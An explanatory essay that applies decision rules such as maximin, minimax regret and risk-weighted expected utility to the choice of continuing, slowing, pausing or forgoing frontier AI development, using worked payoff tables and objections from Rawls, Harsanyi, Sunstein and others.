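# Maximin, minimax regret and risk-weighted verdicts on continuing frontier AI development

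## What is being decided, and how do the decision rules work?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Maximin, minimax regret and risk-weighted expected utility are rival rules. Under each of them, it can be right to turn down a gamble that expected value favours. Researchers in statistics, economics and philosophy developed these rules without AI in mind.

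They bear on AI because a few companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive work. Here, "advanced AI" means such systems, including superintelligence, and "frontier development" means the work now leading toward them. People who want to build these systems and people who want to ban them largely agree that the good outcomes are enormously good and that the bad ones include human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They disagree about what to do, partly because they disagree about how much weight the bad outcomes deserve.

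### The options in late 2026

Four courses of action are under discussion. A society can continue frontier development at whatever speed competition produces, slow it, pause it and resume later, or forgo advanced AI by never building it. Real proposals often combine two of these, so it helps to break a few proposals into their parts.

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, favours slowing down. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. The company had put off pretraining its next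 model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (roughly, how reliably a model does what its developers intend), according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

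Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who slows down a little when he should stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and push hard for an international slowdown deal during the pause. If the talks fail and China's leadership seems determined to race, Lifland would resume as slowly as the competition allows.

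OpenAI's position is harder to place, but for now it amounts to continuing, with possible stops later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also of 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman describe building smarter AI as imperative and propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would agree on capability thresholds and could pass one only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

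Their most quoted line is that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. This only ranks two outcomes, and hardly anyone would rank them the other way. It is not an argument for forgoing superintelligence, because it leaves open the hard question of whether to accept some chance of the worse outcome while trying for something better than both.

A bill in the US Congress would put outright forgoing into law. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Its definition includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover most or all "advanced AI". A separate clause would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has its rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie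 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the ban as permanent, the pause as temporary, and the bill's prospects as poor. An American statute would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so the bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence worldwide.

The British proposal would set a condition on building AI, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four options. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, covering human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit. If no developer could meet the condition, holding to it would mean a pause, possibly a very long one.

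A decision rule cannot rank policies by itself. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) lists three things that anyone comparing policies has to settle first: what counts as welfare, which actions are feasible, and what people know about the consequences. Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible concerns the second, while the claim that a pause is undesirable concerns the first and third. Lifland disputes both claims. Two people can use the same decision rule and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about welfare, feasibility or what is known about the consequences.

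### Why leave expected value at all?

Expected value has the advantage of accounting for every outcome and its probability. One complaint is that very small probabilities can determine the decision.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a future in which ten billion people live extraordinarily happy lives at any given time, for a billion years. If each year of such a life counts as one unit, that future is worth 10¹⁹ units. Now suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000. Nearly all of that probability goes to middling futures, which are by far the most likely in Pettigrew's model, so the chance of the wonderful future rises by only about one in ten billion. Multiplied by 10¹⁹ units, that still adds about a billion units in expectation. If the same money could instead save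 a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only around seven thousand years of life. Almost all of the donation's expected value comes from a change in probability that nobody could measure.

Some people accept this result, while others take it as a sign that something is wrong with the rule. With AI, the same arithmetic can give an overwhelming reason to stop if stopping slightly reduces extinction risk, or an overwhelming reason to hurry if hurrying slightly raises the chance of a vast and happy future.

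Another complaint is that maximising expected value leaves too little room for caution. Defenders usually reply that the values can already reflect caution. A second million dollars matters less to most people than the first, so they have reason not to gamble with the first. Pettigrew gives an example where this reply fails because each gain is worth as much as the last. Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, so maximising expected value means choosing it. Yet it seems quite reasonable for her to take the sure 49, giving up one species on average to avoid the risk of seeing none.

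Over a lifetime of such weekends, the gambler sees more birds, so a defender of expected value might reasonably argue for taking the gamble each time. That argument is much weaker when the bad result is human extinction, because there would be no later gambles to make up for the loss.

Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the probability that a new one would turn out well. A confident estimate therefore risks what Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call "incredible certitude", a strong belief that lacks a credible foundation. Their paper is mostly about how well AI copes with missing data, but the same concern applies here. Economists use the terms ambiguity and deep uncertainty for cases where a person can list the possibilities but has no good basis for assigning them probabilities. Maximin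 and minimax regret don't need those probabilities.

### The rules

All the rules start with a list of options and a list of states. A state is a way the world might be that the decision-maker does not control, such as "advanced AI turns out safe". The function *w*(*c*, *s*) gives the value of choosing option *c* when the true state is *s*.

The first step is uncontroversial: strike out any option that some other option matches in every state and beats in at least one. After that, as Dominitz and Manski put it, there is no single best way to go on, only more or less reasonable ones. Expected value, which philosophers usually call expected utility, gives each state a probability *p*(*s*) and picks the option with the highest

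EU(*c*) = sum over all states *s* of *p*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*).

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in 1950. It gives each option a score equal to its worst result,

worst(*c*) = the minimum over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*),

and picks the option with the highest score. Whatever else an option might deliver counts for nothing.

Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought this too pessimistic and suggested looking at missed opportunities instead. The regret of an option in a given state is its shortfall from the best that any option on the menu would have achieved in that state:

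regret(*c*, *s*) = [the maximum over all options *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*)] − *w*(*c*, *s*).

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across the states is smallest. An option's regret depends on which other options are available, so adding an option can change how the rule ranks two existing ones.

Risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, is the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, published in 2013. It keeps the probabilities but bends them. Order an option's possible results from worst to best, *u*₁ up to *u*ₙ. Then

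REU = *u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(chance of at least *u*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The formula starts with the worst result, which is the least the chooser can get, and adds each successive improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function *r* rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, and a convenient choice is *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ. Setting *k* = 1 gives expected utility, while *k* above 1 gives less weight to improvements and more to bad results.

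Sheila's gamble is worth *r*(½) × 100 birds to her, so she prefers the sure 49 once *k* passes about 1.03. The gamble is worth about 35 birds at *k* = 1.5, a level Pettigrew calls moderate, and 25 at *k* = 2. So *k* = 2, the value used in the examples below, describes someone fairly cautious but not paralysed. Such a person gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster about as much weight as expected utility would give a 19 per cent chance, because 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

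Unlike expected utility and REU, maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, which helps when nobody can defend a probability estimate. But it also means that a state with a one-in-a-million chance counts as fully as one with an even chance, once it is on the list of possible states.

### A first table

The simplest version of the AI decision has two options and two states. It leaves out slowing and pausing for now, because neither settles whether anyone eventually builds advanced AI.

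| | AI is safe | AI is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 |
| Forgo | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are illustrative. Zero stands for extinction or something about as bad, 40 for a world that carries on without advanced AI, and 100 for a world that survives and gets its benefits. Neither option beats the other in both columns, so the first step eliminates neither and the choice of rule matters.

Maximin picks Forgo because the worst result of forgoing is 40, while the worst result of building is 0. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI researcher who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, came close to this reasoning in a statement that Cappelletti quoted. Uribe thought the outcome might be very good or very bad, and concluded that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

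Minimax regret uses the regret of each option, which is the difference between its result in the table and the best result available in the same state. If AI is safe, the best available result is 100, so the regret is 0 for building and 60 for forgoing. If AI is deadly, the best available result is 40, so the regret is 40 for building and 0 for forgoing.

| | AI is safe | AI is deadly | Largest regret |
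|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Forgo | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The smaller of the two largest regrets is 40, and minimax regret picks Build.

Maximin and minimax regret are both considered cautious, but they give opposite answers on the same four numbers because they guard against different things. Maximin guards against ending up badly off, and minimax regret guards against ending up far below what was possible. On this table, giving up a cure for most diseases when AI would have been safe is a bigger shortfall than dying when the alternative was a world worth 40. Some readers will find that comparison perverse, but it follows from the numbers. Anyone who rejects it should probably ask whether 40 is too low a score for a world that merely continues.

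The other two rules need a probability. Let *p* be the chance that AI is safe. The expected utility of building is 100*p*, and forgoing gives 40 for certain, so expected utility picks Build when *p* exceeds 0.40. Under REU with *k* = 2, building is worth 100*p*², so REU picks Build only when *p* exceeds the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. Someone who puts the chance of safety at 55 per cent should therefore build under expected utility and forgo under REU. A higher *k* represents greater caution and raises the threshold, to 0.74 at *k* = 3 and 0.91 at *k* = 10. As *k* grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and REU comes to agree with maximin unless building carries no risk.

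How much of this depends on the 40? The next table changes that number and leaves the other two alone.

| Value of forgoing | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected utility builds if *p* exceeds | REU (*k* = 2) builds if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forgo | Build | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 40 | Forgo | Build | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 60 | Forgo | Forgo | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Maximin gives the same verdict in every row, because any number above zero is better than zero. Minimax regret changes its verdict at 50, halfway between the best and worst results. In a table this small, it gives the same verdicts as expected utility with a 50% chance of safety, even though it uses no probabilities. The top row represents the view that almost all the value of the future depends on advanced AI. On that view, expected utility recommends building even if the chance of disaster is 98%.

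The list of states matters as much as the values. Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen action can change markedly with the states a person is willing to consider, even when the menu, the values and the rule stay fixed. In this example, all four rules select Build (100 against 40) if the "deadly" column is removed, and Forgo (40 against 0) if the "safe" column is removed. Much of the public disagreement about AI may be about which states to take seriously, in which case no choice of rule will settle it.

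Amodei has an objection to any table of this sort. In the November essay he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. He is right that it does, but the table can account for this if "Build" means building with as much care as anyone can manage and "deadly" means the state in which that care falls short. Amodei's optimism is then a claim that *p* is high. Lifland's reply, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China, is a claim that *p* is a good deal lower without those things. This disagreement matters a great deal to expected utility and to REU. It makes no difference to maximin or minimax regret, because no improvement in the odds changes the recommendation of either rule as long as the deadly state stays on the list.

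The most questionable assumption is in the bottom row, which gives forgoing a value of 40 in every state, as if a society could decline advanced AI and nothing terrible would follow. Häggström makes the same assumption in his fog analogy, since a stopped car is in no danger from the canyon. Amodei denies that stopping is safe, and wrote in September that not building AI may leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. If he is right, at least one number in that row should be much smaller, and maximin favors forgoing only if that number is above zero.

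## When does avoiding the worst case mean not building advanced AI?

The argument from maximin to forgoing advanced AI has four premises.

1. Building advanced AI might kill everyone.
2. Forgoing it could not lead to anything that bad.
3. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the disaster is.
4. Without reliable probabilities, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is best.

If all four claims are true, nobody should build advanced AI. The claim that AI might kill everyone requires only that this be possible, so someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent can accept it as readily as someone who puts it at 90 per cent. The row of 40s in the payoff table represents the claim that forgoing AI could not be as bad.

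Hardly anyone sets out the argument in full. Several writers get close, but most of them turn out to rely on something else.

### Who argues this way?

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, write that with stakes this high, merely probabilistic confidence that people can control AI is not acceptable. That sounds like maximin, since someone who won't tolerate any remaining chance of disaster, whatever the gains, is considering only the worst case.

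Hunt and Yampolskiy spend most of their article, however, arguing that control is impossible. To control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and check those explanations and predictions. They think only someone as intelligent as the machine could do this. They therefore compare even a "safer" AI to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber".

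The verdict depends on the number of live rounds. Five rounds in a six-chamber revolver leave a chance of safety of about 0.17, well below the 0.40 that expected utility requires in the first table, so even someone with no aversion to risk would refuse to play. With one round, the chance of safety is about 0.83. Building is then worth 83 under expected utility and 69 under REU with *k* = 2, so both rules favor building. REU favors forgoing only when *k* exceeds about 5. Maximin rules out playing in both cases, but the argument for refusing needs it only when there is one round, which is not the case Hunt and Yampolskiy describe.

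They also asked for a pause, not a permanent ban. More recently, Yampolskiy has argued that humanity has already lost the battle for control, and in an interview with Triggernometry (2026) he urged a shift to narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks).

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) need maximin even less. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. If the chance of safety is 0.01, building has an expected value of 1 in the table, compared with 40 for forgoing. Their case would fail if the chance were 0.95, but the maximin argument would be unaffected.

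In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not its probability is high. They observe that most experts who warn of extinction regard the risk as unclear and do not claim that it is high. They base the obligation on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law that they argue is now a general principle of international law. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

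The precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI, but not to forgo it. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm, or repairing it afterwards. Repair is impossible after extinction, but a state could try to make disaster less likely by licensing and testing AI systems while companies kept building them. Anyone who uses the principle to argue for abstention has to explain why the worst case alone should decide the matter.

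### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known explanation of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. He thought they would judge each arrangement by its worst position, as maximin does.

Rawls did not think maximin was a sensible rule in general. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) sets out three conditions that he thought would justify it. The first is that the chooser has no reliable probabilities. The second is that the chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The third is that the options maximin rejects have outcomes "that one can hardly accept". Rawls thought the case for the rule was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest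 degree, though he later wrote that the lack of probabilities played only a minor part.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, holding that people should take precautions against the worst case when all three are met. Sunstein repeats Gardiner's example, in which one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and another will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. You have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. Most people would take the second option, because an extra $50 isn't worth much to them and being shot is intolerable.

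Gardiner also requires the outcomes to be realistic, so that only credible threats count. He thinks climate change fits the principle well because its harms are uncertain and possibly catastrophic, while the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable. He said much the same about genetically modified crops. Sunstein says the crops example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason for some care in applying the principle to a new technology.

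### Does AI meet the conditions?

**Reliable probabilities.** Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no basis for an answer. Economists such as Milton Friedman have denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices can always be treated as if they rested on probabilities. Sunstein replies that his dogs' reactions to cars and strangers also imply probabilities. The dogs still face real uncertainty, and a probability inferred from behaviour may not be worth acting on.

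Complete ignorance is rare, though, and Sunstein thinks regulators can usually put at least rough bounds on a risk. Sometimes those bounds are enough to decide whether to build. Building has the higher expected utility when the chance that AI is safe is above 0.40, so a range of 0.70 to 0.95 favors building and a range of 0.05 to 0.30 favors forgoing it. A more precise estimate is needed only if the range includes 0.40. The range of opinion among people who work on AI clearly does, since Yudkowsky and Soares are far below that figure and plenty of developers are above it.

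One response is to treat every state as equally likely. With two states, the chance of safety is 50 per cent, and building has the higher expected value, 50 against 40. But if someone splits the deadly state into one in which AI escapes control and one in which a person uses it to kill everyone, the chance of safety falls to a third, and forgoing AI has the higher expected value, 40 against 33. The verdict changes although nothing about AI has, which illustrates why Sunstein calls the equal-chances principle essentially arbitrary.

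So AI meets this condition fairly well, but the condition may matter less than it seems to. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than the absence of probabilities. This fits with Rawls's later view that the probabilities were a minor matter.

**Little care for further gains.** AI seems not to meet this condition. Sunstein says that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Some of the strongest opponents of building advanced AI agree about the gains. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer and control might bring abundance and flourishing that would not be possible without it. In the table, forgoing AI gives up 60 of the 100 points available if AI is safe, a far more serious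 loss than an extra $50.

A defender of forgoing could argue that narrow AI would supply most of the benefits. If it raised the value of forgoing from 40 to 95, the condition would hold, since only 5 points would remain to be gained. But maximin would hardly be needed, because minimax regret would also favor forgoing, and expected utility would favor building only if the chance of safety were above 0.95. Sunstein describes a similar worry, that the argument for maximin becomes trivial when avoiding a catastrophe requires giving up almost nothing, since everyone would pay a dollar to avoid one.

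Another defence doesn't depend on the size of the gains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports a proposal by Jonathan Aldred that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. If extinction is one of them, people can care a great deal about curing disease and still refuse to accept any risk of extinction to achieve it. A serious drawback of this view is that it also rules out accepting a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction in return for ending all disease.

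A less extreme view sets a floor. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing goods. Most chose to maximize the average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. Someone who took the same attitude to the future might give up large gains to keep humanity above a floor. This seems the most promising way to defend maximin here, but it supports forgoing advanced AI only if the world would stay above the floor without it.

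The case for maximin requires that only the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be, but the worst outcome of the option that maximin recommends must also be acceptable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Rawls faced a related difficulty in defending his principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that maximin alone could not establish this principle, as he later acknowledged. Some rival principles also guarantee everyone an adequate minimum, so rejecting them does not avoid an intolerable outcome.

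The same would happen to the argument against AI if developers could guarantee that building it would leave humanity with an adequate minimum. Nobody can guarantee that at present, but the more pressing question is whether anyone can guarantee an adequate minimum without AI.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was a bad rule even for Rawls's purposes. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines that you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly, and the plane might crash. The worst result of taking it is death and the worst result of staying is a poor job, so maximin requires you to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who lived by the rule could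 never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

He objects that it is irrational to let a possible disaster settle a decision no matter how unlikely it is. The objection applies to AI, since maximin would rule out building advanced AI even if the risk of extinction were one in a billion. Probably few opponents of AI would go that far.

The natural reply is that Rawls's conditions rule out the Chicago case, because airlines have accident statistics and the person choosing cares a lot about having the better job. Harsanyi anticipated this reply. He grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the option it recommends has about as much expected utility as the best option. When the two rules differ substantially, he thinks the sensible approach is to maximize expected utility.

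That goes further than his examples can support. The dangers of planes, bridges and streets have small, roughly known probabilities, and expected utility works best in such cases. They are a poor guide for someone who cannot tell whether a risk is 5 per cent or 50. But opponents of AI can't fully rely on the reply from Rawls's conditions, because the prospect of enormous gains makes AI rather like the job in Chicago. They need to show that those gains matter little beside the risk, for example by appealing to a floor.

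Other economists have objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks the objection is mistaken when probabilities are unknown. An infinitely risk-averse person turns down a gamble even at excellent odds, but someone who doesn't know the odds isn't rejecting odds they know to be good. The objection is stronger when people can put bounds on the risk and even the upper bound is very low.

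### Sunstein's compromise

Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that the rule is usually "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows exceptions, including some cases where regulators cannot assign probabilities at all.

In the 2024 paper he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. He compares an option that could yield anything from −5 to 10 with another that could yield anything from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first, to avoid the −6. That is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but if the difference doesn't matter, the chance of getting 15 rather than 10 seems more important. People can make this sort of comparison without knowing any probabilities, if they can say roughly how much better or worse each outcome is.

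In the AI table, the worst results of the two options differ by 40 points and the best results by 60. If only points count, the potential loss from forgoing is larger, and Sunstein's test leans towards building. If forgoing is worth 60 points, the two differences are reversed and the test leans towards forgoing. In a table this small, minimax regret makes the same comparison. Sunstein's examples suggest that he would give extra weight to a difference between life and death, but he doesn't say how much.

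He warns that a society that paid to remove every hazard with a catastrophic worst case could end up poor, with no money left to address serious harms that were 90 per cent likely. New technologies may also bring what he calls "miracles", the opposite of worst cases. He still endorses strong protective measures against possible catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. Such measures could be much less restrictive than forgoing AI.

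### Manson's objection

A precaution can do harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and people could treat it with iron acetate. Losing the lake would do 12 units of harm, and the treatment would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work.

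| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because treatment could leave people with both a dead lake and sick animals. Under minimax regret, treatment is better, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Which option counts as cautious therefore depends on the rule. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly precautionary answer. Others prefer minimax regret as a reading of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

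In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson made a more general version of this point against what he called the catastrophe principle, under which any activity that might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe requires a remedy. Turner and Hartzell explain his objection by comparing it with a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended believing in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only as insurance. Similarly, a precaution might always lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle rules out both taking the precaution and doing without it.

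In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) makes a similar complaint about broad versions of the precautionary principle. He says that trying to be cautious about everything would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) says one of the main criticisms of the strong principle is that it overlooks the risk of harm in every policy.

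We can see how this affects the case against AI by adding a state in which AI would be safe and the world would be doomed without it. For example, an engineered plague might kill everyone unless advanced AI stopped it.

| | AI is safe | AI is deadly | AI is safe, and the world is doomed without it | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forgo | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Both options now have a worst result of zero, so they tie under maximin. A common way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst results, which are 100 for building and 40 for forgoing. Building is then the better choice, even though the argument began as a case for abstention.

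Gardiner's requirement of realism is the best answer to Manson. If the plague is only a story that nobody can rule out, it doesn't belong in the table, and maximin again recommends Forgo. Defenders of precaution also point out that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually far from equal. But the requirement has to apply to both options. It would be unfair to demand strong evidence that a world without AI could end in disaster while accepting a bare possibility that AI could cause one. The standard can't be too demanding either. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence people require before counting something as a threat, the less the precautionary principle can help with the uncertain cases it was meant for.

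Once the list contains only credible threats, maximin depends only on whether the worst outcome of building AI is worse than the worst outcome of forgoing it. If the doomed world were worth 5 instead of 0, because a few people survived, maximin would favor forgoing AI. If it were worth −10, because it was worse than extinction, maximin would favor building it. Harsanyi's example depends on the same kind of comparison, since he assumes that nobody who stays in New York will die in the near future for some other reason. If staying could also be fatal, maximin would not favor the tedious job.

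Maximin supports forgoing advanced AI only if the worst credible future without it is milder than the worst credible future with it. Catriona McKinnon's argument for climate precautions, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meets the equivalent condition more easily. She compares a "Methane Nightmare", in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible, with "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people spend money on precautions they turn out not to have needed. Wasting a lot of money is plainly the milder outcome.

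## Could forgoing advanced AI end as badly as building it?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks Hunt and Yampolskiy were wrong to compare building AI to Russian roulette, since someone who declines to play is unharmed. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery, because the patient is also in danger without the operation. Part of the danger he has in mind is ordinary ageing and illness, which kill individuals but leave humanity going. For maximin, it matters more whether civilisation as a whole could come to a terrible end without advanced AI.

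People who think it could may be making any of these claims:

- Permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe in itself, even if it were peaceful.
- A stalled civilisation would stay exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters until one of them destroyed it.
- Only advanced AI could end that exposure.

It is possible to accept one of these and reject the others, and they affect the decision rules differently.

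### Stagnation as a catastrophe in itself

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counted permanent stagnation, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. He used the term for anything that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and a civilisation that stopped advancing for good would never achieve most of what it could have.

This question matters most to longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. Suppose humanity gives up advanced AI, lives on Earth for another 100,000 years about as well as it does now, and then dies out in a volcanic eruption. Suppose also that this future is worth a billionth as much as one in which civilisation spread across the stars. Stagnation would then lose almost as much value as extinction this century.

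On the scale in the payoff table, where the best future is worth 100, forgoing AI would then be worth 0.0000001. Expected utility would favour building if the chance of safety were above one in a billion, and REU with *k* = 2 would if it were above about one in 32,000. Minimax regret would also favour building. Maximin would still favour forgoing, because 0.0000001 is more than zero. Stagnation is "as bad as extinction" only in that it loses nearly as much, and maximin does not count missed gains.

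The billionth is also easy to dismiss too quickly. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, about ten trillion people would live over 100,000 years. Someone can think those lives matter a great deal and still reject the billionth, perhaps because they don't think a future's value rises in proportion to the number of people in it.

### State hazard and step hazard

The claim about exposure is a greater threat to maximin, because it could bring the worst result of forgoing AI down to zero. It concerns state hazard, which builds up for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished this from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a new level.

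*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. An AI model in use is a state hazard, because it has more chances to do harm the longer it is used. Training a stronger model is a step hazard, because nobody yet knows what the new model will be like. If developers slow down, they take the same steps over a longer period, so the step hazard is unchanged and the state hazard grows. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

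Forgoing advanced AI would permanently avoid its step hazard, but it would not remove existing dangers such as nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff with no rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay in one spot.

A constant risk of destruction, however small, makes destruction certain in the end. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years.

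The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Natural disasters can account for very little of that risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have at least an 89 per cent chance of surviving natural risks for another 100,000 years. If a stalled civilisation is doomed, the cause will almost certainly be something people have made.

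At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting about 105 years carries the same total risk as a single step in AI development with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Gan uses a much higher figure for AI, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed advance to systems that outperform the top human experts has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At 0.1 per cent a year, waiting would take nearly 1,400 years to carry as much risk. On numbers like these, the exposure argument gives no reason to hurry, though it still counts against waiting for ever.

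### When does faster growth lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, two economists, have worked out the most detailed version of the argument that standing still is dangerous. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The total danger is the sum, over every level a civilisation passes through, of

danger per year at that level × years spent at that level.

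If the danger per year, summed over all future years, is *X*, the chance of surviving indefinitely is *e*⁻ˣ. Faster growth lowers *X* because it reduces the number of years spent at each level without changing the danger per year at that level.

Suppose a civilisation faces a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction each year for a century, then 0.3 per cent a year for the next, and then reaches a level of technology that makes it safe. Its chance of getting there is about 67 per cent. If it moves twice as fast, the chance rises to 82 per cent, even though the more dangerous period starts 50 years earlier. If it stops at the first level, it avoids the more dangerous period and has better odds for the first 400 years than at the original pace. But it never becomes safe, and its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero.

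The argument depends on there being a safe level to reach. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that without one, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed, so moving faster cannot make it more likely. But they show that faster growth can still bring it sooner, because stopping at a primitive and fairly safe level could delay it for a very long time.

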